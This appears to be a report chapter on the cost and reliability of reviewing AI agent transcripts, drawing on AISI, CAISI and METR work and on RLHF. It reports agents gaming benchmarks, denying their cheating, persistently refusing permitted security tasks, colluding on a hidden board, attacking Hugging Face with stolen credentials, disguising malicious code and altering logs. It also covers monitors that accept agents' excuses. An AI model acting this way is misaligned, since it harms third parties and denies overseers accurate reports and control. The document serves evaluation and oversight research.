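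If a harmful action occurs only once, in a single run, the model has only one chance to detect it. Such actions matter most after an incident. In its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR (2026) had to delegate much of the reading to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents".

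## Test transcripts at the UK and US AI institutes

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have searched their stored transcripts for reasons to distrust their test scores. The usual score is a pass rate, the share of tasks that a model solved. AISI's first large search mainly found reasons why pass rates might be too low, while CAISI looked for cheating, which makes them too high.

### What 6,390 attempts contained

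In October 2025, AISI published a study of 6,390 transcripts from its private cyber-security tests. Nine models from two developers, all unnamed, each made ten attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Many of the transcripts had more than 10,000 words. If the average was 10,000, one person would need about 4,400 hours to read them all, or well over two years of full-time work.

The researchers read only a selection of failed attempts from ten of the tasks and used what they noticed to decide what to measure more widely. Some measurements, such as the number of messages in a transcript or how often the agent called each tool, needed no understanding of the text. For others, they searched for set phrases or had a language model check the agent's messages.

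Reviewers reading the transcripts noticed that one model kept refusing tasks and typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags. About 30% of the model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in these were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Across 710 attempts, it used the submission tool 60,000 times, or about 85 times per attempt.

A pass rate counts these refusals as ordinary failures. Their effect on the model's score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If the model had refused 30% of attempts at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at each task, and the refusals would have made it fail few additional tasks. If it refused the same tasks every time, those tasks would look too hard for it even though it had never tried them.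 The second pattern seems closer to what happened, since this model ran almost no commands or code on seven of ten tasks that no model solved. AISI thinks it might have scored much higher without the refusals, but nobody can tell from the transcripts how much higher.

Other agents tried a task and then gave up. Three models wrote messages with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the others. On the unsolved tasks, these messages became more common as a run went on, and the agents called fewer tools around them. One agent thanked the user for taking part and said goodbye.

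AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two agents called a tool less than half of the time, although they were instructed to do so on every turn. Whenever an agent sent a message without a tool call, the software prompted it to continue, and these exchanges used up its token budget. AISI suggests that rewording the instructions might help, so some of the failures may be due to the test rather than the model.

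Checking messages with a model was cheap. GPT-4.1 read each message an agent had written and decided whether it contained a given statement, such as a claim that the task couldn't be solved. Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, or 33 pence per transcript. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost about £2,100. But GPT-4.1 saw only the agent's commentary, one message at a time, without the tool outputs or any hidden reasoning.

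The results also depended on whether a method counted transcripts or messages. The keyword search counted transcripts with at least one match, while the model's checks measured the share of messages that matched. A single refusal in a run of several hundred messages barely changes that share. In the model's checks, the newest model from each developer hardly ever refused or gave up, but the keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of the transcripts from one of these two models and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

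AISI only spot-checked the model's answers and treated them as accurate when presenting the results. It acknowledges that a better study would have validated the answers statistically and followed a fixed protocol for the manual reading.

### A refusal scanner in seven steps

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who work at AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations, describe a more careful procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They illustrate it by building a scanner, an automatic check that runs over many transcripts. The scanner looks for refusals in runs on Cybench, the set of 40 security tasks on which Transluce had found a leaked flag.

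1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether anything had gone wrong in the test that would make its scores misleading.
2. **Organise the transcripts.** They removed empty and incomplete runs and stored the rest with details such as the model and the score.
3. **Read some of them.** The scores were unexpectedly low, so they opened low-scoring runs. In several, the agent had declined a step as too dangerous or stopped halfway.
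4. **Narrow the question.** "Did the test work?" became "did refusals cause the failures?", with a list of signs to look for.
5. **Build the scanner.** A model reader sorted each run into one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoided the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal to attempt it at all.
6. **Validate it.** They compared the scanner's answers with a person's.
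7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals by model, and could also have rerun the affected tasks.

The software for this is Inspect Scout, a free tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. Like Docent, it has a model read transcripts in bulk and cite the messages that support each answer. Users write each scanner as a short program, which can call a model or just search for text. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can also label transcripts in the viewer and have the software compare those labels with a scanner's results.

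Before using a model, Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. They then reviewed the results by hand and saw that models refused in many different ways, sometimes without any of these words. Keywords had worked in the earlier AISI study because one model repeated nearly the same sentence thousands of times.

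Dubois and colleagues gave the model the whole transcript at once, although AISI had found in the earlier study that checking one message at a time was more reliable. They did so because an agent may refuse at first and comply later, and a model given only one message can't distinguish this partial refusal from a persistent one. In early trials on 10 and then 20 runs, the model sometimes carried on with the security task instead of judging the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make its job clear.

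Models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts, so a scanner that reads a whole transcript may miss something. Dubois and colleagues leave open how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts grow. They recommend splitting long transcripts where the question allows it. They also recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, since models sometimes report content that isn't there.

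People still have to read transcripts before anyone builds the scanner and again to validate it. The first reading can be selective, but validation needs a more systematic sample. For the first reading, Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, and reading only the start and end of some transcripts.

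### Precision, recall and a labelled test set

To validate a scanner, a person labels a set of transcripts, and the researchers use the labels to calculate the scanner's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and its recall (the share of real cases that it flags). Suppose 50 of 400 transcripts contain a refusal (these are the positives), and the scanner flags 45 transcripts, of which 40 are positives. Its precision is 40/45, or 89%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. The F1 score combines them as

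*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

which here gives 0.84. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is less useful when a behaviour is uncommon. This scanner is 96% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would still be 87.5% accurate.

Dubois and colleagues report that, on 400 labelled transcripts, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. These are excellent results for a test set with many refusals. Assuming the usual formula, with refusals as the positives, an F1 of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means that the scanner made one error and that at least 200 transcripts contained a refusal. With fewer refusals, one error would have lowered the score further. The result is therefore no evidence of how well the scanner would find a behaviour that occurs once in every 100 runs.

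Some details of the example are also inconsistent. The text names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. It describes the labelled set of 400 as a quarter of the data, but 400 is about a third of the 1,247 transcripts mentioned earlier. The example is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of any model.

One researcher labelled all 400 transcripts, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. For subjective behaviours, Dubois and colleagues recommend several labellers. They also recommend hiding the scanner's answers from labellers, which would avoid the anchoring problem in the projects that used model drafts.

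The validation also led the researchers to change the scanner. Some agents had abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, and the researchers decided to count this as an indirect refusal. They then compared the revised scanner with the same labelled set. A scanner adjusted to fit one set of transcripts will tend to do better on that set than on new ones, so a fair final score would require reading and labelling a second set.

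### Why rare behaviour keeps human labour expensive

If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of transcripts, a random sample of *n* transcripts contains about *rn* positives. To get 50 positives at a rate of 1%, a researcher needs

*n* = 50 / 0.01 = 5,000 transcripts

Labelling 5,000 transcripts at 2.5 hours each, the time for an average coding run, would take 12,500 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Nearly all of that time would go on transcripts without the behaviour.

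If the scanner flags 45 of 50 positives, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. A sample of 1,000 transcripts would be enough if only ten positives were needed, but if the scanner flagged nine of those ten, the interval would be about 60% to 98%. Both intervals assume perfect labels, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

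Researchers can read fewer transcripts by using an enriched sample, which includes a higher share of likely positives. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are positive, and a scanner flags 200 transcripts, including 90 of the positives. A person can read the 200 flagged transcripts in about 500 hours, find the 90 positives and calculate that the scanner's precision is 45%.

Recall is harder to estimate because the other ten positives are among the 9,800 transcripts that the scanner didn't flag. Suppose the person also reads a random 500 of these, which takes another 1,250 hours. Each positive in this sample represents about 20 (9,800/500) among all the unflagged transcripts.

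| Positives found among the 500 | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 20 | 82% |
| 2 | 8% | 39 | 70% |

The true recall in this example is 90%, which isn't among the likely estimates. Finding one more positive moves the estimate by more than ten points. If the person finds none, they still can't rule out a rate of about 0.6% among the unflagged transcripts, which would mean 59 missed cases and a recall of 60%. If they found one positive among the 500 and mistakenly pooled everything they had read, the scanner would appear to have found 90 of 91 positives, or 99%. An enriched sample therefore greatly reduces the reading needed to measure precision, but most of the reading needed to measure recall remains.

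Researchers can reduce that cost by starting with a deliberately broad scanner. Dubois and colleagues give the example of flagging every run in which the agent used the internet, then reading those runs to see which agents had looked up the answer. This works well if the broader sign nearly always accompanies the behaviour, but the researcher has to be sure that it does.

Another way is to collect examples separately. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes a hand-reviewed collection that METR built because it had no reliable labels for testing its own monitors. It contains runs in which agents misbehaved unprompted, runs in which someone had prompted them to misbehave, and runs confirmed to be harmless. Researchers can produce as many positive examples as they need by prompting, but prompted cheating may be easier to recognise than unprompted cheating. A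 scanner's recall could then be higher on the prompted examples than in practice.

### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI published its search for cheating in December 2025. It defines cheating as any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works. According to CAISI's *Background*, this depends on the evaluator's intention, not the model's. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any rule in its instructions, and some of CAISI's instructions had been missing rules.

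In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three model readers judge each transcript. Each receives:

- a rubric for that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what not to count, and an "other" category for anything unexpected
- the full transcript, including tool outputs
- the run's original score and information about the intended solution

Each reader gives its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging reduces false alarms, but it could exclude a case that only one of the three readers noticed. If the other two count as zero, a confidence of 10 from the first gives an average of 3.3.

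People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently earned a pass.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Successful cases | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up published answers | 4 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the software | 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault | 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Produced the required effect without using the intended weakness | Not stated | 4.8% |

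CAISI presents these shares as lower bounds, since the readers may have missed cases.

The SWE-bench Verified figures show why CAISI considered it infeasible to read every transcript. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once, producing 2,490 transcripts. At 2.5 hours each, reading them all would take about 6,200 hours, or nearly 900 hours for each of the seven cases. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have had only about a one in four chance of containing any of the seven.

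### False alarms

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the team began with "overzealous" model readers that flagged too many transcripts. A human reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that every model reader misses. The team read the flagged transcripts, refined the rubric and kept the human labels to test later versions. Transcripts on which the three model readers disagreed helped the team find unclear rules.

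Many errors came from missing information. The readers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so the team gave them the score. On security tasks, where the designers hide flags in many ways, the readers often mistook the intended solution for a shortcut. They became much more reliable once they had a description of the intended solution. Clearer rules in the agents' own instructions also reduced false alarms, presumably because the readers could then see what the rules forbade.

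CAISI doesn't publish a false-alarm rate, so the amount of human review needed to produce the table is unknown. If three out of four flags were false, reviewers would have had to check 44 flags to confirm the 11 cases on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

Some of these improvements also depend on a reference solution, which reviewers of everyday work seldom have.

### Effects on scores and tests

CAISI reports the share of transcripts with successful cheating rather than corrected scores, but some corrections are simple to work out. All five cases of code that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Counting them as failures would lower its score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.0 percentage point. Both cases of looking up later code came from OpenAI's o3, which would lose 0.4 points. These corrections matter only when models' scores are close, and they could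 be slightly too large, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it.

On CVE-Bench, counting the cheating as failure would lower the average pass rate across all models by 4.8 points. CAISI's version of the benchmark has only 15 tasks, and CAISI found that several models had exploited the same weaknesses in particular tasks. The effect on one model's score could therefore be much larger than the average, and comparisons that counted cheating as success would favour the models that cheated.

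CAISI responded by changing the tests. Its coding tests now run without internet access, and in its security tests agents can install software and visit only approved sites. It also rewrote its instructions, which had been too vague in some places and too strict in others. For example, the CVE-Bench instructions had forbidden agents to look up further details, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code to inspect it. If agents still break the rules, CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if they are rare, or adding a model judge to mark them as failures if they are common.

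### Later searches

*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit, reports several times as many cases of cheating on Cybench as earlier work. This fits CAISI's warning that its figures were lower bounds. But the higher count could come from a better search, different transcripts or a broader definition of cheating. Only a better search would mean that earlier reviewers had missed cases in the transcripts they checked.

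The number of transcripts that need review depends heavily on whether the definition of cheating includes failed attempts, because attempts are much more common than successes. CAISI checked 14 models for flag guessing on Cybench. All of them had tried to guess a flag without solving the task, and none had guessed correctly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts and finds them in every model tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. At that rate, finding 50 positives would take a random sample of about 355 transcripts, compared with about 17,000 at the 0.3% rate of successful cheating that CAISI found on Cybench.

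AISI used a model to find the attempts and estimated how many it missed by testing it on cases people had already identified. With this method, people don't have to read thousands of clean transcripts. But the known cases may be the more obvious ones, so the model could miss a larger share of the rest.

Two quicker ways of reviewing a run did badly in the same study. One was to ask the models about their own cheating, but when AISI did this, the models didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half of the time. The other was to read only the agent's reasoning, which would save a lot of time because it is usually a small part of a transcript, but the models often cheated without mentioning it there. A reviewer therefore has to read the actions and their results, which takes much longer.

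AISI still has people review transcripts for its published capability results to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. It doesn't say what share of the transcripts they read. It warns that the review delays results and that pressure to publish quickly could leave too little time for it.

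## The Hugging Face investigation: three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in an internal system for installing software. They used this message board to look for ways to trick the benchmark's automatic scorer. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents active on the board had shifted their attention to Hugging Face, mainly to look for information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July.

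This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three people carried out the investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They worked in OpenAI's San Francisco offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only on site and stayed until ten each night.

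### More than a century of reading

By the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. OpenAI removed some of the exact figures from the published report, so any estimate of the total token count has to assume an average transcript length.

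One person reading 240 words a minute would need about 156 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 200,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work. If the investigators worked 12 hours a day, they had 216 hours between them, enough to read one such transcript and part of another. Scanning all 1,300 at 650 words a minute would still have taken about 75,000 hours.

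The message board was much smaller. Excluding files, it held about 63,000 messages, which one person could have looked at in 175 hours at ten seconds each. But few of them made sense alone. The first was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which an agent posted after concluding that its task was impossible. To understand messages like this, the investigators needed the transcripts, which showed what the agent had been doing when it wrote them.

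### Agents that read for the investigators

OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript, including the analysis of the message board. The same amount would pay human readers about $2 an hour for 200,000 hours of reading.

OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At the higher limit, the model could in principle have read all 1,300 transcripts, at three million tokens each, in about ten minutes. The main constraint was then how much of the model's output three people could read and check.

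The three investigators gave most of their questions to analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often split the work among other agents, which split it again. They also ran twelve scans of all the transcripts for behaviour such as joining the attack, deceiving people and trying to warn someone.

In each scan, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up some surrounding passages, and wrote a report with the most notable examples. The investigators read selected examples and checked what they could. They also read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts, but an agent had usually chosen those parts.

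Together the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages once would take about 35 hours, a sixth of the time the investigators had on site. METR says the reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. To check a claim, the investigators also had to go back to a transcript that was itself difficult to follow. A short plan like those shown in Transluce's Analysis Plans might have made the design of each analysis easier to check, but the investigators would still have had to read the results.

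The investigators had six days, which was not enough time to read much of the analysis from the scans for large joint projects and for team structures, or from the final scan for attempts to evade security checks. Even after the models had condensed billions of tokens, people would have needed a few weeks to read the results.

### Finding out what was missing

A reviewer who receives transcripts from the company under investigation needs to know whether the important ones are included. The investigators checked this with little effort by taking random messages from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. If that agent's transcript wasn't in their collection, the collection was incomplete.

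On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis agent matched only three of the 15 to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the collection covered roughly 30% of the activity. By that estimate, most of the attackers' activity was in transcripts the investigators hadn't seen.

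OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it selected the transcripts with a simple text search for agents that had used the board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, a likely author in six, and no author in one.

METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample result of 99 out of 100 roughly supports this, with a 95% confidence interval from about 95% to nearly 100%. The collection contains a little over 90% of the activity because parts of many transcripts are missing.

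The extra transcripts changed the investigators' conclusions as well as their confidence. Cotra told The Indian Express that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published an account that was based on less than a third of the attackers' activity and lacked the evidence about how the agents worked together.

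The tracing test also indicates how much an analysis agent can miss. In the sample of 15, the agent found only half of the authors that OpenAI later located in the same transcripts. For the final sample, the investigators told it to search exhaustively and to try other methods if it failed. A missed author would make the collection look less complete than it was, so this kind of error is no reason to doubt the final figure. A wrong match would make the collection look more complete, but with 100 messages people could have checked every match by hand.

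### A task with known answers

The investigators also needed to know when each agent had acted, to establish which agent had discovered something and which had copied it. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. An analysis agent wrote a program that found the points in each transcript where the agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

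To test the method, they hid known times and compared them with the estimates. Across about 139,000 cases, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easy. The estimates were much worse in stretches with few known times, and the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

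Nobody had to read a transcript in full to obtain these error rates. The investigators could delegate the work, find some mistakes in it and still know roughly how far to trust the result. But they had no known answers for why an agent had joined the attack or whether it had meant to deceive someone, so they could not tell how far to trust delegated work on those questions.

### Errors that the investigators found

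METR reports several mistakes by its analysis agents, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a figure. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. When the investigators asked an agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong, although it also found real conflicts between agents. A model that sorted the board's messages by project confused two of the main projects so often that the investigators merged them.

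The scan for agents that considered warning a person about the cheating or the attack returned ten cases. Only three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anyone. METR publishes no estimate of how many cases its scans missed.

Some conclusions would hold even if the scan had missed many cases, including the conclusion that few agents considered warning someone. If the scan had found only one in four of those agents, the true number would be between 12 and 24, still less than 2% of the collection.

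The evidence about motives is weaker. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour and labelled the reasons they gave. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Asked to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

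METR reports that many cases were ambiguous and that the investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully. Using 100 transcripts reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but if the model that read them tends to interpret ambiguous reasoning the same way every time, that tendency would affect the whole sample. The investigators also read passages themselves that support the claim that the agents were mainly targeting the scorer, but analysis agents had chosen most of those passages.

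The investigators were allowed to study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, which made mistakes harder to correct. They wrote much of the report elsewhere, and some questions came up when they could no longer open the transcripts. For example, one agent seemed to agree to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. The analysis agent hadn't made clear whether the other agent went ahead, and the published report leaves this open. The investigators also lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they quote.

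Outsiders can check even less, because the investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 word for word and they had to paraphrase others. Agents had also altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, and the investigators know of several more that their scan missed.

### Readers that adopt the agent's view

GPT-5.6 Sol's most consistent fault was that it tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was supposed to examine. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous".

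In one run, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code. It described the change as a temporary diagnostic test, apparently to make it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode never made clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the original account might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have too.

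The other agents had no authority to approve anything at Hugging Face. Their approval would carry no weight with someone who knew how the agent had obtained its credentials, but it would have seemed important to the agent. The second opinion didn't help here because it came from the same model reading the same kind of material.

It isn't always obvious when a charitable reading is wrong. Another agent considered a method because it would look less suspicious. The analysis agent argued that the concern was an automatic filter, not a person. That may well be true, but to be sure, an investigator would have to read the surrounding steps, which the analysis agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

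METR doesn't establish why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved this way. One likely reason is that the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, which gave a justification for almost every action. A reader summarising such a transcript can easily repeat the justifications as fact. The checklist in the Microsoft study similarly repeated the agent's mistaken claims.

The agents' private vocabulary made this worse. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task in a way they thought the scorer would punish, and they hoped to find something called a "ResetNexus" that would restart their targets. Wijk said such terms often confused the analysis. A reader who doesn't know whether something the agents mention exists has little to go on except how the agents talk about it. By the end, he said, the investigators felt able to converse in the agents' language, which suggests they had read enough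 to judge some of the agents' claims for themselves.

METR expects the bias to have affected its report. The summaries may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deceptive behaviour, and they may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that everything was worse than it appears.

The finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable to this problem. The scans found only a few weak examples, but a credulous reader would report the same even if deception had been more common. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their dedicated monitoring, which was still unfinished, had found nothing notable. METR accepts that its scans could have missed much clearer cases, especially if there were only a few.

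Changing the instructions to the analysis agents improved the results somewhat. Investigators could also give one model the complete transcript and another only the actions and their outputs, then have people examine the episodes on which the two disagree. If the model that saw the agent's reasoning was regularly more lenient, the investigators would know roughly how much the reasoning had influenced it. The comparison would be less useful for questions about intent, since much of the evidence for intent is in the reasoning.

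### A reader that took part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, so the investigators were relying on it to report misconduct by other instances of the same model. It accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. All or nearly all of the rest were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. Of the 1,196 transcripts supplied for the third visit, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

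They also worried that reading hundreds of transcripts in which agents help each other to cheat might make GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to do the same. During the attack, it had cooperated with other agents on work that it recognised as unwanted. The investigators didn't notice any lies in its analysis, but METR writes that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

Carelessness is enough to explain the errors the investigators found. Greenblatt told The Indian Express that the models were "a little bit sloppy", and that because none could read all of the data, each could form a wrong impression and pass it on. But a summary's wording may not show whether an error was careless or deliberate. In the case of the malicious code change, two analysis agents played down a deception, and the investigators report no specific evidence that either did so on purpose.

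Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the models that helped him but thinks this will probably change. If it does, finding no obvious lies will be less reassuring, because a model capable of misleading investigators would presumably avoid them.

METR doesn't describe any analysis by another company's model. Comparing analyses by two developers' models would have offered some protection against a model that favoured others from its own developer. Having people read randomly chosen passages protects against both careless and dishonest analysis, because the model doesn't choose what they see. The investigators read some passages this way, but they don't say how often they agreed with the model.

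### Agents' judgement compared with people's

The investigators considered their analysis agents significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. METR had reached the same conclusion about agents and human experts in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a large amount of unpublished information to that study.

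The May report also gives some reason to take possible deception seriously. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to begin running on their own without people knowing. The investigators therefore couldn't treat GPT-5.6 Sol as a neutral instrument, although none of this is evidence that it misled them.

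The investigators think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful reports, with a better sense of how certain each claim was. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

### What people could have done by hand

Despite these faults, METR judges that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, and the reading time supports this. Without models, three people could have searched the transcripts for keywords, read a few thousand messages and followed a handful of agents closely. They would probably have made fewer mistakes about those agents, but they could hardly have traced projects involving hundreds of agents over several days.

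However, OpenAI partly determined how much time was available. It originally invited the investigators for two days and defined the questions and dates they could cover. After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of data that would have made them more confident they had seen everything relevant. OpenAI preferred to continue with the transcripts they already had, because the complete set would have taken much longer to prepare. It provided most of what they wanted only after the tracing test exposed the gap.

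With more time, people could have checked the model readers much better, though they still could not have read everything. Reading a random 1% of the text would take about 2,000 hours, or about five weeks for ten people. They could write down what happened in each passage before seeing the model's account, then count the disagreements. If deceptive acts were reasonably common, they could measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol described one as innocent, but the sample would be too small to find something that one agent did once.

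The incident lasted well beyond the week the investigators studied. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. OpenAI's report covers the full two months in less depth.

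METR called for broader access before it published its findings. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't test their explanations of its behaviour by putting it in the same situation again.

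## Human feedback in training: from short clips to runs of many hours

When developers train a model on human judgements, the reviewers' mistakes can affect the model's behaviour. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on clips that took a few seconds to judge. An agent's run can take hours to read, which makes each judgement more expensive and probably less accurate.

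### Comparing clips of one or two seconds

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without showing them a score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to increase its predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare.
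3. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like a piece of behaviour, learned from all the choices so far.

Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, yet the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which no scoring formula existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

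Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which rating time was roughly proportional to clip length. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs, and Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

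Reading two coding transcripts of average length to compare them takes about five hours, so 5,500 comparisons would take 27,500 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Developers also can't collect all the comparisons at the start, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start for the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over.

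### One verdict for every step

The reward model gives each step a score, and the total determines which clip a person is likely to prefer. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the total scores of clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B)))

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

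Only the totals appear in the formula, so one verdict can't identify the step that earned it. Suppose the shop's owner prefers the invented discount-code run to another whose total score is 0. Here are two of the many ways to explain the choice:

| Step | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the price calculation | +2 | 0 |
| Rewrites the failing test | −1 | +1 |
| The other four steps | 0 | 0 |
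| Total | 1 | 1 |

Both explanations give this run a 73% chance of winning, but rewriting the test was a fault under the first and the only thing worth rewarding under the second. Other comparisons could show which is right, such as one between two runs with the same correction, only one of which rewrote the test. A run of 40 or 300 steps has far more possible explanations than a two-second clip, and developers need enough varied runs to rule out the wrong ones.

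### How much a noisy comparison is worth

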